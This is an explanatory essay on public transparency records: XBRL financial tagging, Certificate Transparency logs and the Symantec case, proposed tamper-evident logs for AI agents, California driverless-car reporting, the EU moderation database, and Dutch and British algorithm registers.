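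Accounting researchers compared companies that had to use XBRL in the year after the mandate with similar companies that did not yet have to. Around the publication of annual reports, spreads widened for the XBRL companies relative to the others, trades moved the price more, and people traded less. The drop was sharpest for small trades, which the researchers took as a sign of small investors. The new format seems to have increased at first the advantage it was supposed to reduce, though the effect may have weakened in later years.

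The measures are indirect. Spreads also reflect dealers' other costs, and methods for isolating the part due to better-informed customers are unreliable, although that part seemed to increase too. Large institutions sometimes split their orders, so a small trade may not come from a small investor. The size of the format's effect is also a little odd, given how few people used it. In a Columbia University survey of 26 analysts and investors, only two (8 percent) were using XBRL data. Perhaps a few well-equipped firms were enough to worry dealers.

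### Which investors had the tools

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2017), in *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. After XBRL was introduced, small institutions' response to the news in annual reports increased more than large institutions' did. Small institutions traded more, reacted faster and were more likely to trade immediately after publication. Their stock picks around those dates also improved more than those of large institutions.

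Both results can be true, because a small institution is still a professional investor. A fund with three analysts could not pay staff to copy figures from thousands of reports, but it could probably buy or write software to read the tags, which gave it data its largest rivals already had. An individual with a few thousand dollars in shares had little use for a tagged file without such software, and good programs were scarce in the early years. The tags could therefore help small funds catch up with large ones while leaving individuals further behind both. Terra's small depositors were at a similar disadvantage. None of this is proven for XBRL, since these studies inferred investors' knowledge from trading and did not observe who used the tags.

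Later evidence fits this explanation. In 2018 the SEC required companies to use inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the ordinary web version of the report so that people and software can read the same page. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* summarises research that found narrower spreads after the change and more individual investors opening annual reports. Prices also absorbed the news faster. Share prices often keep drifting in the same direction for weeks after a report as investors work out what it means, and inline XBRL reduced this drift by 3.5 to 5 percent over 90 days.

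Individuals benefited when the record came in a form they could open with software they already had. But opening a report is only the second of the four steps, and narrower spreads also help people who never open one. None of this research tested whether individual investors drew better conclusions from the accounts, and AI assistants may since have changed what those investors can do with them.

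Companies also disclosed more once their accounts became easier to process. At first they tagged only the main financial statements in detail, but later they also had to tag individual figures in the footnotes, which explain matters such as debts, leases and pensions. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once detailed tagging began, compared with similar companies not yet required to do so. The kinds of footnote that grew suggest that companies were responding both to regulators and to other readers. A company risks little by leaving out a figure if hardly anyone will notice, but software that compares competitors' footnotes makes the gap obvious. An individual investor could benefit from the extra figures without reading a footnote, through an analyst's report or a more accurate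 share price.

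## Public logs of website certificates

Better-informed share prices can help an investor who never opens a company's accounts. Website certificates are a clearer example of an open record that helps people who don't read it. Web browsers reject most certificates unless the issuer has submitted them to public logs, and hardly anyone who benefits has ever looked at the logs.

### What a certificate does

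When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the real site. The site sends a certificate, a signed file that links its address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to issue certificates, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address.

Browsers trust certificates from hundreds of authorities, and a dishonest or careless authority can issue one for a site without the owner's knowledge. With such a certificate for a bank's site, a criminal who intercepts a customer's connection can read the customer's password without triggering a warning. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes this attack as the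 event that prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

No law created this system. Google developed it, and from January 2015 its Chrome browser required logging for one class of certificate. Chrome and Apple extended the rule to most certificates in 2018. It works like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to at least two logs.
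2. Each log's server returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the promises when someone visits the site, and rejects a certificate that lacks them.
5. Programs called monitors download the logs' new entries and search them for certificates that nobody authorised.

*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) points out that the logs accept a certificate without checking whether the site's owner asked for it. A fraudulent certificate with valid promises from the logs therefore works in a browser until somebody notices it.

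### How a log proves that nobody has altered it

An operator might want to delete an embarrassing entry. To make this detectable, each log uses a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. This is the tree for a log of eight certificates:

```
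                     root
              /                \
         H1234                  H5678
        /     \                /     \
     H12       H34          H56       H78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H3 is the hash of the third certificate, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and so on up to the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. Anyone with the certificate can then do the rest:

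1. Hash the certificate to get H3.
2. Combine H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the operator had altered the certificate, H3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion entries that is about 30, or less than a kilobyte at the usual 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can detect deletions. This gives the log some of the permanence of Bitcoin's ledger without thousands of computers holding copies.

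The proof shows that a record is in the tree and unaltered. It does not show that the record is true, since a fraudulent certificate gets the same proof as an honest one. It also can't show that the log is complete, because a certificate that was never added has no effect on the tree's hashes. Certificate Transparency's completeness comes mostly from browsers, which make an unlogged certificate nearly useless for attacking their users.

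A dishonest operator could still sign a promise and never add the certificate, or show different trees to different people. Browsers could catch a broken promise by asking for a proof at every site, but this would reveal people's browsing to the log operators, and no major browser does it. Chrome instead sends Google a random sample of certificates from users who have opted in, and Google checks them against the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses automated proofs to show that, without this sampling, the system reliably identifies a guilty authority only if the logs are honest. For the certificates that Google checks, it can identify one even when the logs are dishonest, as long as Google is honest.

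Sampling protects large groups much better than individuals. If Google checks each certificate with probability *p*, and participating browsers receive a fraudulent one *n* times, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 percent (an invented figure), an attack on 300 people who each receive the certificate once would have a 95 percent chance of being caught, while an attack on one dissident would have a 1 percent chance.

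### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

In September 2015 Symantec, one of the largest authorities, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google found it in the logs and that it came from an internal Symantec test. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 such test certificates. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

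In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found suspicious certificates from several authorities, roughly 270 by Symantec's count. Some came from CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* puts the confirmed cases at 127. Google's Chrome team wrote that the problem had grown to at least 30,000 certificates, but that appears to be roughly how many Symantec's four partners had issued. These might need rechecking, but nobody showed that all of them were wrong.

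This investigation began with the logs, but the logs alone were not enough to complete it. They contained no sign that CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, or that another partner had let untrusted staff issue certificates. Those facts came from audit reports and Symantec's answers to the browser makers.

Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates in January 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. In *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Google set out a gradual withdrawal of trust, ending in October 2018, and Mozilla adopted a similar timetable for Firefox. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor. Site owners had to replace certificates that may have been sound. One complained on Chrome's public forum that Google was hurting "innocent bystanders", and another replied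 that an authority that had lost trust could not keep part of it.

In this case, the logs helped produce accountability without public understanding. Chrome users could benefit without knowing that the logs existed, so measuring the public's comprehension would have missed the benefit. The result also depended heavily on one company, Google, which owned the first affected domain, ran some of the logs, searched them, and made the browser that imposed the penalty.

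The number of attacks the logs have prevented is much harder to estimate. Google had no reason to think the google.com certificate had put its users at risk. The best evidence of the logs' value is that they exposed careless certificate authorities, which are easier for attackers to exploit.

### How few organisations do the reading

Anyone may run a monitor, but few site owners could manage it. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Most owners therefore rely on someone else's monitor.

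The same study searched five monitors for certificates belonging to the thousand most popular websites. Each monitor missed between 12.6 and 52.3 percent of the certificates that the five found together. These averages give most weight to sites with huge numbers of certificates. For example, the monitor crt.sh missed 14.4 percent of certificates, but its results were incomplete for only 104 of the 982 sites that had certificates. Google's monitor missed a larger share of certificates and had incomplete results for 546 sites.

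Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the five monitors, disputes the findings. In *Reliability of Monitors*, an online discussion that Kimura (2023) began, he wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of longer results, had counted certificates that browsers would reject, and couldn't name one valid certificate that his service had missed. He has a commercial interest, but a smaller test in the same study partly supports him. Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew which certificates the monitors should return. Four monitors, including SSLMate, returned all of them within eight hours. Several weeks later, Facebook's monitor was still missing 21.

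*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found 12 outside monitoring services, but only six had a working search. Sun and colleagues detected 14 potential flaws in those six. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from it by writing the address as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Certificate Transparency has no built-in way to check the monitors, so Sun and colleagues propose programs that would compare the monitors' results.

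The logs also have few operators. By Treitz and Künnemann's count, each major browser trusts seven or eight. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that most large authorities get their promises mainly from logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, three companies that also issue certificates. Sectigo, for instance, used one of its own logs and one of Google's, which met the requirement for two separate operators but left Google as the only outside check on Sectigo.

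Even a well-equipped owner can miss an entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by Cloudflare. Cloudflare operates logs and sells monitoring to other companies, yet it learned of these certificates only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses, and its filtering was inadequate for the number of legitimate certificates. It had never switched on alerts for some of its domains because they were too noisy. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It calls the discovery lucky because Fina could have left them out of the logs, since most software that connects to the service does not require logging.

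### What an AI log would need

Engineers have proposed similar logs for AI. *Right to History* (2026) proposes recording an AI agent's actions in a Merkle tree, and cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only a 3-kilobyte proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes also anchoring an agent's records on a blockchain. It points out that trusting a log's operator makes no sense when the operator is a party to the dispute.

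These designs copy the tree, which was probably the easiest part. Certificate Transparency also depended on five conditions that AI logs mostly lack.

| Certificates | AI logs |
|---|---|
| All have the same basic fields | Fields vary between systems, with a few legal minimums |
| A violation is a certificate the site's owner did not authorise | Some rules are this precise, but "unfair" and "unsafe" are not |
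| Software can search for violations | Software can check the precise rules |
| Owners know what they requested and have a reason to look | People affected often don't know that an entry exists, and usually can't see it |
| Browser makers can reject certificates | Regulators can impose penalties, but other software rarely refuses an unlogged action |

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes small, uniform records that are easy to store and verify. A shared format would be of limited help, because judging a hospital's record could still require very different knowledge from judging an employer's.

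Violations are harder to define for AI systems than for certificates. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that wrongful issuance of a certificate, unlike tampering with a log, can't be proved conclusively from the records. Someone has to ask the site's owner, who knows whether the certificate was authorized, whereas a job applicant rejected by an AI system doesn't know what a fair system would have decided.

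*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log for software that helps a public agency assess grant applications. With the right reference files, an outsider could verify that the agency had used the approved model and instructions, had assessed the file the applicant sent, and had not changed the output afterwards. These checks would rule out some serious abuses, but they would not show that the assessment was good, because a biased model would pass them all if the agency had approved it.

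To be complete, AI logs would need something like browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a durable receipt for a decision about what an AI system may do, but presents it as local evidence rather than a public transparency system. Such receipts would be more useful if other parties required them. For instance, a bank could refuse a payment from an AI agent unless the request included an independent log's signed promise to record it.

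The face-matching system at the police station has no such gatekeeper. If an officer enters a colleague's number as the second verifier when the colleague never saw the picture, a Merkle tree will preserve the false entry. The tree will still pass every check if the officers run the search on another system that keeps no log.

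## Public logs of automated systems: driverless cars in California and content moderation in Europe

Violations are harder to define for automated systems than for website certificates, but California and the European Union have both required companies to keep public logs of such systems. Starting in 2014, California required companies testing driverless cars to report when a human had to take over. Since September 2023, the European Union has collected a statement of reasons from large online platforms each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. Both let the companies decide much of what the logs contain.

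### What counted as a disengagement

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing driverless cars. Its old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report disengagements each year. A disengagement happened when the car left autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, companies listed the road type, the cause, and whether the car or a person had ended autonomous mode. They had to describe the cause in enough detail for "a non-technical person" to understand, so the state evidently expected some lay readers.

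The safety condition gave companies a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report. For example, a test driver might see a cyclist wobble and take the wheel, although the car might have slowed down by itself a moment later. The company then decides whether safety required the takeover. It might replay the scene in a simulator and report the event only if the simulated car hits the cyclist. A rival that reports every precautionary takeover would look worse, even if its cars were just as good.

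The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, but the old regulation was narrower. If the regulator could misstate what belonged in the count, companies probably interpreted the rule differently too.

Campaigners used the written descriptions early on. Collision Repair Mag's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* quotes Simpson, of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, who told a DMV workshop that the cars sometimes failed to see pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and low branches. Simpson concluded that a human driver must be able to take over. This was a reasonable use of the reports, because a single honest description can show that a kind of failure happens, though it is much harder to establish how often.

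### Miles per disengagement

Each year, news sites and bloggers ranked companies by their test miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Baidu had one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo had one per 13,219.

Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles with 110. With only six events, Baidu's rate could owe a great deal to luck. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one disengagement per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000, and Waymo's rate of about one per 13,200 is well inside that range. The data therefore could not show which company had the lower underlying rate, let alone which had the better cars.

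Companies also chose where to test, which can reverse their ranking. In this invented example, two firms each drive 100,000 miles. The easy roads are quiet suburban streets, and the hard roads are in a crowded city centre.

| | Easy roads | Hard roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A: miles | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm A: disengagements | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Firm A: miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 500 | 3,448 |
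| Firm B: miles | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm B: disengagements | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| Firm B: miles per disengagement | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,235 |

Firm B drives twice as far between disengagements on both kinds of road, but a newspaper would rank Firm A almost three times better. A reader can correct for this by applying each firm's rates to the same journey. Over 50,000 miles on each kind of road, Firm A would have 105 disengagements and Firm B about 53.

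Readers of the real reports could not make this correction because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but only a monthly mileage total for each car. Outsiders did not know how many of those miles were in the city centre.

The California DMV warned against ranking companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), its announcement of the last full year's results, says that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies had objected for years. Waymo said in 2020 that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities, and Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, said it was a myth that the measure showed readiness for commercial service. The companies were right on this point, though they had an obvious interest in getting rid of an embarrassing number. The ranking also rewarded companies for testing on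 quiet roads and for training drivers to hesitate before taking over, a bad habit for someone supervising an experimental car.

### What California counts now

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV dropped disengagement reports after what it described as collective opposition from the industry to expanding them. Companies must instead report three kinds of event every month, along with their mileage:

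- system failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the car from driving reliably
- immobilisations, when a car without a driver gets stuck
- hard braking, when a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more

The old reports left out cars in commercial service, which now matter most to the public. The DMV proposed extending the counts of failures and immobilisations to these cars.

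Hard braking is the clearest improvement because a sensor can measure it without anyone's opinion. It is still a poor measure of bad driving, since a car that brakes hard for a child running into the road has done the right thing, and cars on busy streets will have to do this more often. The DMV narrowed the definition with this problem in mind, fearing that counting harmless manoeuvres would distort "public interpretation" of the cars' safety.

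For each braking event, companies must report the time, the coordinates and the type of object that made the car brake. The DMV had also planned to ask for a full account of the causes, but withdrew this because it would have taken companies too much labour. That is understandable for an event that may occur thousands of times, but lay readers would have found the account of the causes most useful. Companies must still describe system failures in terms a non-technical person can follow. They also keep some of their old discretion in these reports, since they decide whether the driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution.

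### Crash reports and the comparison with human drivers

Companies have less room to interpret what counts as a crash than what counts as a disengagement. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. California now requires copies of the reports on crashes in the state, and it will keep the June 2025 version of the federal requirements in force even if the federal government repeals them.

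The federal data count crashes but give no expected number to compare them with, so a reader can't tell whether Waymo's total is low. In September 2026 Waymo published an estimate that over 271 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes (841 ÷ 0.82) and 185 actual ones.

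The 185 can be compared with the federal reports. The 1,026 is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on several choices.

Robotaxis must be compared with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities, for the reason the two invented firms illustrate. Crash rates differ a lot between cities. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that robotaxis' advantage over human drivers is widest in Phoenix, so a company could improve its national average just by expanding there.

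The comparison must also count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless-car companies have to report even fairly minor collisions, while people often settle small crashes without calling the police. Waymo's published method adds an allowance for these missing human crashes, based on a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes never reach police records. Without that allowance, the expected number of crashes would fall to about 684 and the reduction to 73 percent. Driverless cars would still show a benefit, but its size depends partly on an estimate of crashes missing from police records.

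Comparing driverless cars with human drivers takes more miles when the harm is rarer. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. That number is so small that either zero or five deaths would be weak evidence of a difference. Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that Waymo's advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method.

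Waymo both made these choices and benefits from the result, so an independent check is important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The two percentages cover different crashes and different miles, so they needn't match, but both strongly favour Waymo. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes.

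Most people will learn about this evidence from someone like Doug Turnbull, who writes a traffic column for an Atlanta newspaper. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, Turnbull (2026) cited Waymo's own research for the claim that its cars have a better safety record than human drivers. A reader who concluded that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes gained mediated understanding, because the insurers' study supports the same broad conclusion. That reader relied on two teams of analysts as well as the columnist, and would have learned little from the federal spreadsheet alone.

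### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain themselves when they remove a post, reduce its reach or suspend an account. The user gets a statement of reasons, and large platforms send a version without personal data to a public database that the European Commission runs. Anyone can search the database, unlike the logs that the AI Act will require, which only authorities can demand. An entry might look like this (the example is invented, and shows only some of the fields):

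```
decision             removal of content
content type         video
date posted          2026-03-12
date of decision     2026-03-14
ground               against the platform's terms
category             other violation of terms
explanation          "Violates our community guidelines"
source               platform's own initiative
automated detection  yes
automated decision   fully automated
```

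The form has had 35 fields since July 2025, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests whether records of decisions preserve what a later reader would need. A reader of this entry learns that software found and removed a video within two days. The entry doesn't identify the guideline or include the video, so the reader can't judge whether the video broke the guidelines.

*Record Sufficiency* does not treat the missing details as a defect, because the database must exclude personal data and is meant to provide transparency on a large scale. But some platforms could say more within those limits. A language model graded one real statement from each of 25 platforms, and the author checked the grades. Only five platforms stated that the content was not illegal, which helps readers tell whether a platform is enforcing the law or its own preferences.

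*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) covers 1.58 billion statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024, or about 6.5 million a day. At ten seconds per statement, one person would need about two years of nonstop reading to get through a single day's entries. Shops and other platforms also submit statements, which are not included in these figures.

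Ordinary users have little reason to consult the database, because the platform tells them why it removed their post and they can't find their own case by name. The best-documented readers are academics who download the entries in bulk. Even they have trouble connecting an entry to the rule behind it. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories to the platforms' own terms.

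### What the auditors found

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared how many decisions each platform made, on what grounds, how quickly and with how much automation. They then checked the results against the platforms' separate transparency reports, published under the same law. They found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

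Comparing a company's two accounts of its moderation can reveal an error without access to any posts, but it can't show which account is right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. Someone who used only the database to find out whether machines or people moderate Facebook would have reached the wrong answer. The platforms may have interpreted "fully automated" differently in the two places, much as companies testing driverless cars could interpret "disengagement" differently.

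*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) combined legal analysis with analysis of a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that the form's structure gives platforms too much discretion over what they reveal. A platform can formally comply by filling in every compulsory field, yet explain very little by choosing a broad category.

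A third early study, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), covers 156 million statements from two months and finds that TikTok took more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. One of the most common reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the "scope" of the service, a label broad enough to cover almost anything. X reported using no automation. The gap between TikTok and X might reflect how strictly each platform moderates, but it might equally reflect what people post there, what each company counts as a decision, or how carefully X fills in the form. A newspaper that used the figure to rank platforms by strictness could therefore mislead its readers.

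Vague categories can also hide important changes. Suppose a platform files 500,000 statements a day under a catch-all category, including those about removing false claims on voting. If these removals rose from 100 to 1,000 a day before an election, the category would grow by only 0.18 percent, a change easily missed. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* ran into this problem. It found no significant change in moderation around the 2024 election, but could not determine whether the platforms had done nothing special or their actions did not show up in the database.

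The same paper found duplicate entries, which probably came from the database itself, and wrong dates, which came from the platforms. Some TikTok entries gave moderation dates earlier than the posting dates. All the platforms completed the compulsory fields, but many left optional ones empty. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) repeated the checks and found that many of the problems persisted despite more attention from regulators.

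These audits are good evidence about the quality of the records but weak evidence about the quality of moderation, because the database never held the posts themselves. The auditors did find that platforms give conflicting accounts of their own moderation. Outsiders could hardly have shown this before 2023, because until then platforms mostly published totals covering six months or more. The finding could help a regulator decide where to investigate, but it does little to explain to users why posts disappear.

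### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a separate route to better data. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form suitable for research. They can also apply for internal data, which might include how a platform profiles its users or flags posts for review, but a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers".

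According to the European Commission (2025), researchers who want the public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Applicants for internal data must also belong to a research organisation and show that they can't get the data elsewhere.

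Platforms had to provide public data first, and many researchers struggled to get it. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* describes rejections, quotas, burdensome security demands and, at X, charges of hundreds of dollars a month. Access has improved on some platforms. By the companies' own figures, TikTok's acceptance rate for applications rose from 34 percent in the second half of 2024 to 76 percent in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rose from 33 to 61 percent.

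Researchers whose applications are accepted may still receive incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include, and that what researchers receive differs from what users see. A study of what teenagers see on TikTok could therefore be wrong even if the researchers made no mistakes.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached their duties, partly because they may have made public data hard to get, as DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X.

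The route to internal data opened in late October 2025, and its first results are poor. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of applying on the day the portal became available. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure. The team applied through the Dutch regulator. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok, replied that they had failed five of seven criteria. It said, among other things, that they had not proved they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure.

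By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) said that nobody had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Four months later, there were still no approvals, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

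A year without a single approval is harder to defend than some delay, which is reasonable when the data might include private messages or viewing histories and a leak would harm users more than the platform. Researchers must also guess what to ask for, because the platforms' catalogues of their internal data are still superficial. Weller added that researchers studying several platforms have to apply separately for each.

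Anyone can open the DSA database, but it lacks the posts needed to judge a decision. Vetted researchers could in principle obtain much richer evidence under the DSA, and the public could learn from what they publish, but no vetted researcher has received any so far.

The EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it includes search functions and the DSA has no category for AI systems. Researchers can therefore also apply for OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT's systemic risks, under the same conditions that the first TikTok applicants failed to meet.

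## Algorithm registers, bias-audit notices and training-data summaries

The EU's moderation database grows much faster than anyone can read it, and few people opened Britain's spending files. Some governments have tried to fix this by asking for a short description instead of the raw record. Dutch agencies describe their algorithms in a public register, New York City employers post summaries of bias audits, and AI developers in California and the EU summarise their training data. A summary is easier to read than a raw record, but it is also easier to slant because the discloser chooses what it says.

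### An entry in the Dutch register

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The register covers public bodies' software of many kinds, from traffic lights to fraud detection. One entry from the Leiden region, Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, concerns Avola, a program that helps staff decide who is entitled to welfare benefits. These are some of its fields:

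```
theme                Social Security
category             Impactful algorithms
status               In use
begin date           08-2025
last change          16 June 2025
impact assessment    DPIA
```

A DPIA (data protection impact assessment) examines the risks to people's privacy. The entry also explains, in language most people could follow, that the program applies decision rules and advises an employee, who makes the final decision.

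Someone applying for benefits could correctly conclude that software would probably advise on their case, that a person would be responsible for the outcome, and that somebody had considered privacy. They could not tell from these fields how often the advice is wrong or how often staff overrule it. The dates are also confusing, because the status was already "in use" at the last change, two months before the program was due to start.

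Blank fields are even harder to interpret. *Social Domain*, an Algorithm Register entry from the small municipality of Doesburg, describes another benefits program, which about 80 municipalities use. The entry's impact-assessment field is empty. Nobody may have assessed the program, or somebody may have done so without the assessment being entered in the register.

### How much the registers cover

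The Dutch register started with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) reports that it now has over 1,300 from more than 500, and that the interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year. These totals count entries, so the same program can be counted more than once. If all 80 municipalities registered the program that Doesburg uses, the total would rise by 79 without the public learning of any new software.

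It is hard to say what share of government algorithms this represents, because any figure depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government, put it at 2 percent after two years. Rotterdam offers a better comparison because the city's Court of Auditors searched for algorithms itself. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the auditors' 2024 report identified more than 60 algorithms that might be risky. That September the city's register listed 20, 12 of which the city classed as low-risk. Even if the auditors had identified all 20, about two thirds of the algorithms they found were missing from the register.

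Dutch agencies could leave algorithms out because registration was voluntary, as the municipality of Beuningen noted in its official gazette (Gemeente Beuningen, 2025). Some may also have been unsure what to include. Utrecht's auditors welcome the city's public list but call it too general, and they find that the city has not made clear which algorithms belong on it (Rekenkamer Utrecht, *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'*, 2025).

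Britain requires central government to register its algorithms, with some exemptions. Each record has a short description for general readers and a longer one with technical details. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 36 new records, and a GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, lists 155. One example in the announcement was the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts, which was unlikely to have worried many people.

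The benefits department was slower, and in April 2025 a minister said it was still finalising records for its existing tools (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). Yet its fraud-detection algorithm had been attracting criticism since its launch about four years earlier (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). A register would be most useful for sensitive systems, though an agency may have good reasons to take longer over them.

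### Who can use an entry

Most of the evidence on readers comes from one early study, ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), which the Dutch interior ministry commissioned. Researchers interviewed 50 people in 43 sessions and watched them click through the register's site.

| View | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The aims and audiences are unclear, and it succeeds at none of the possible aims | 31 |
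| It is not yet very useful to me as a citizen | 28 |
| The texts are hard to read and full of jargon and abbreviations | 28 |
| It is a good initiative | 27 |
| I want to see the decision rules and how an algorithm used my own data | 13 |
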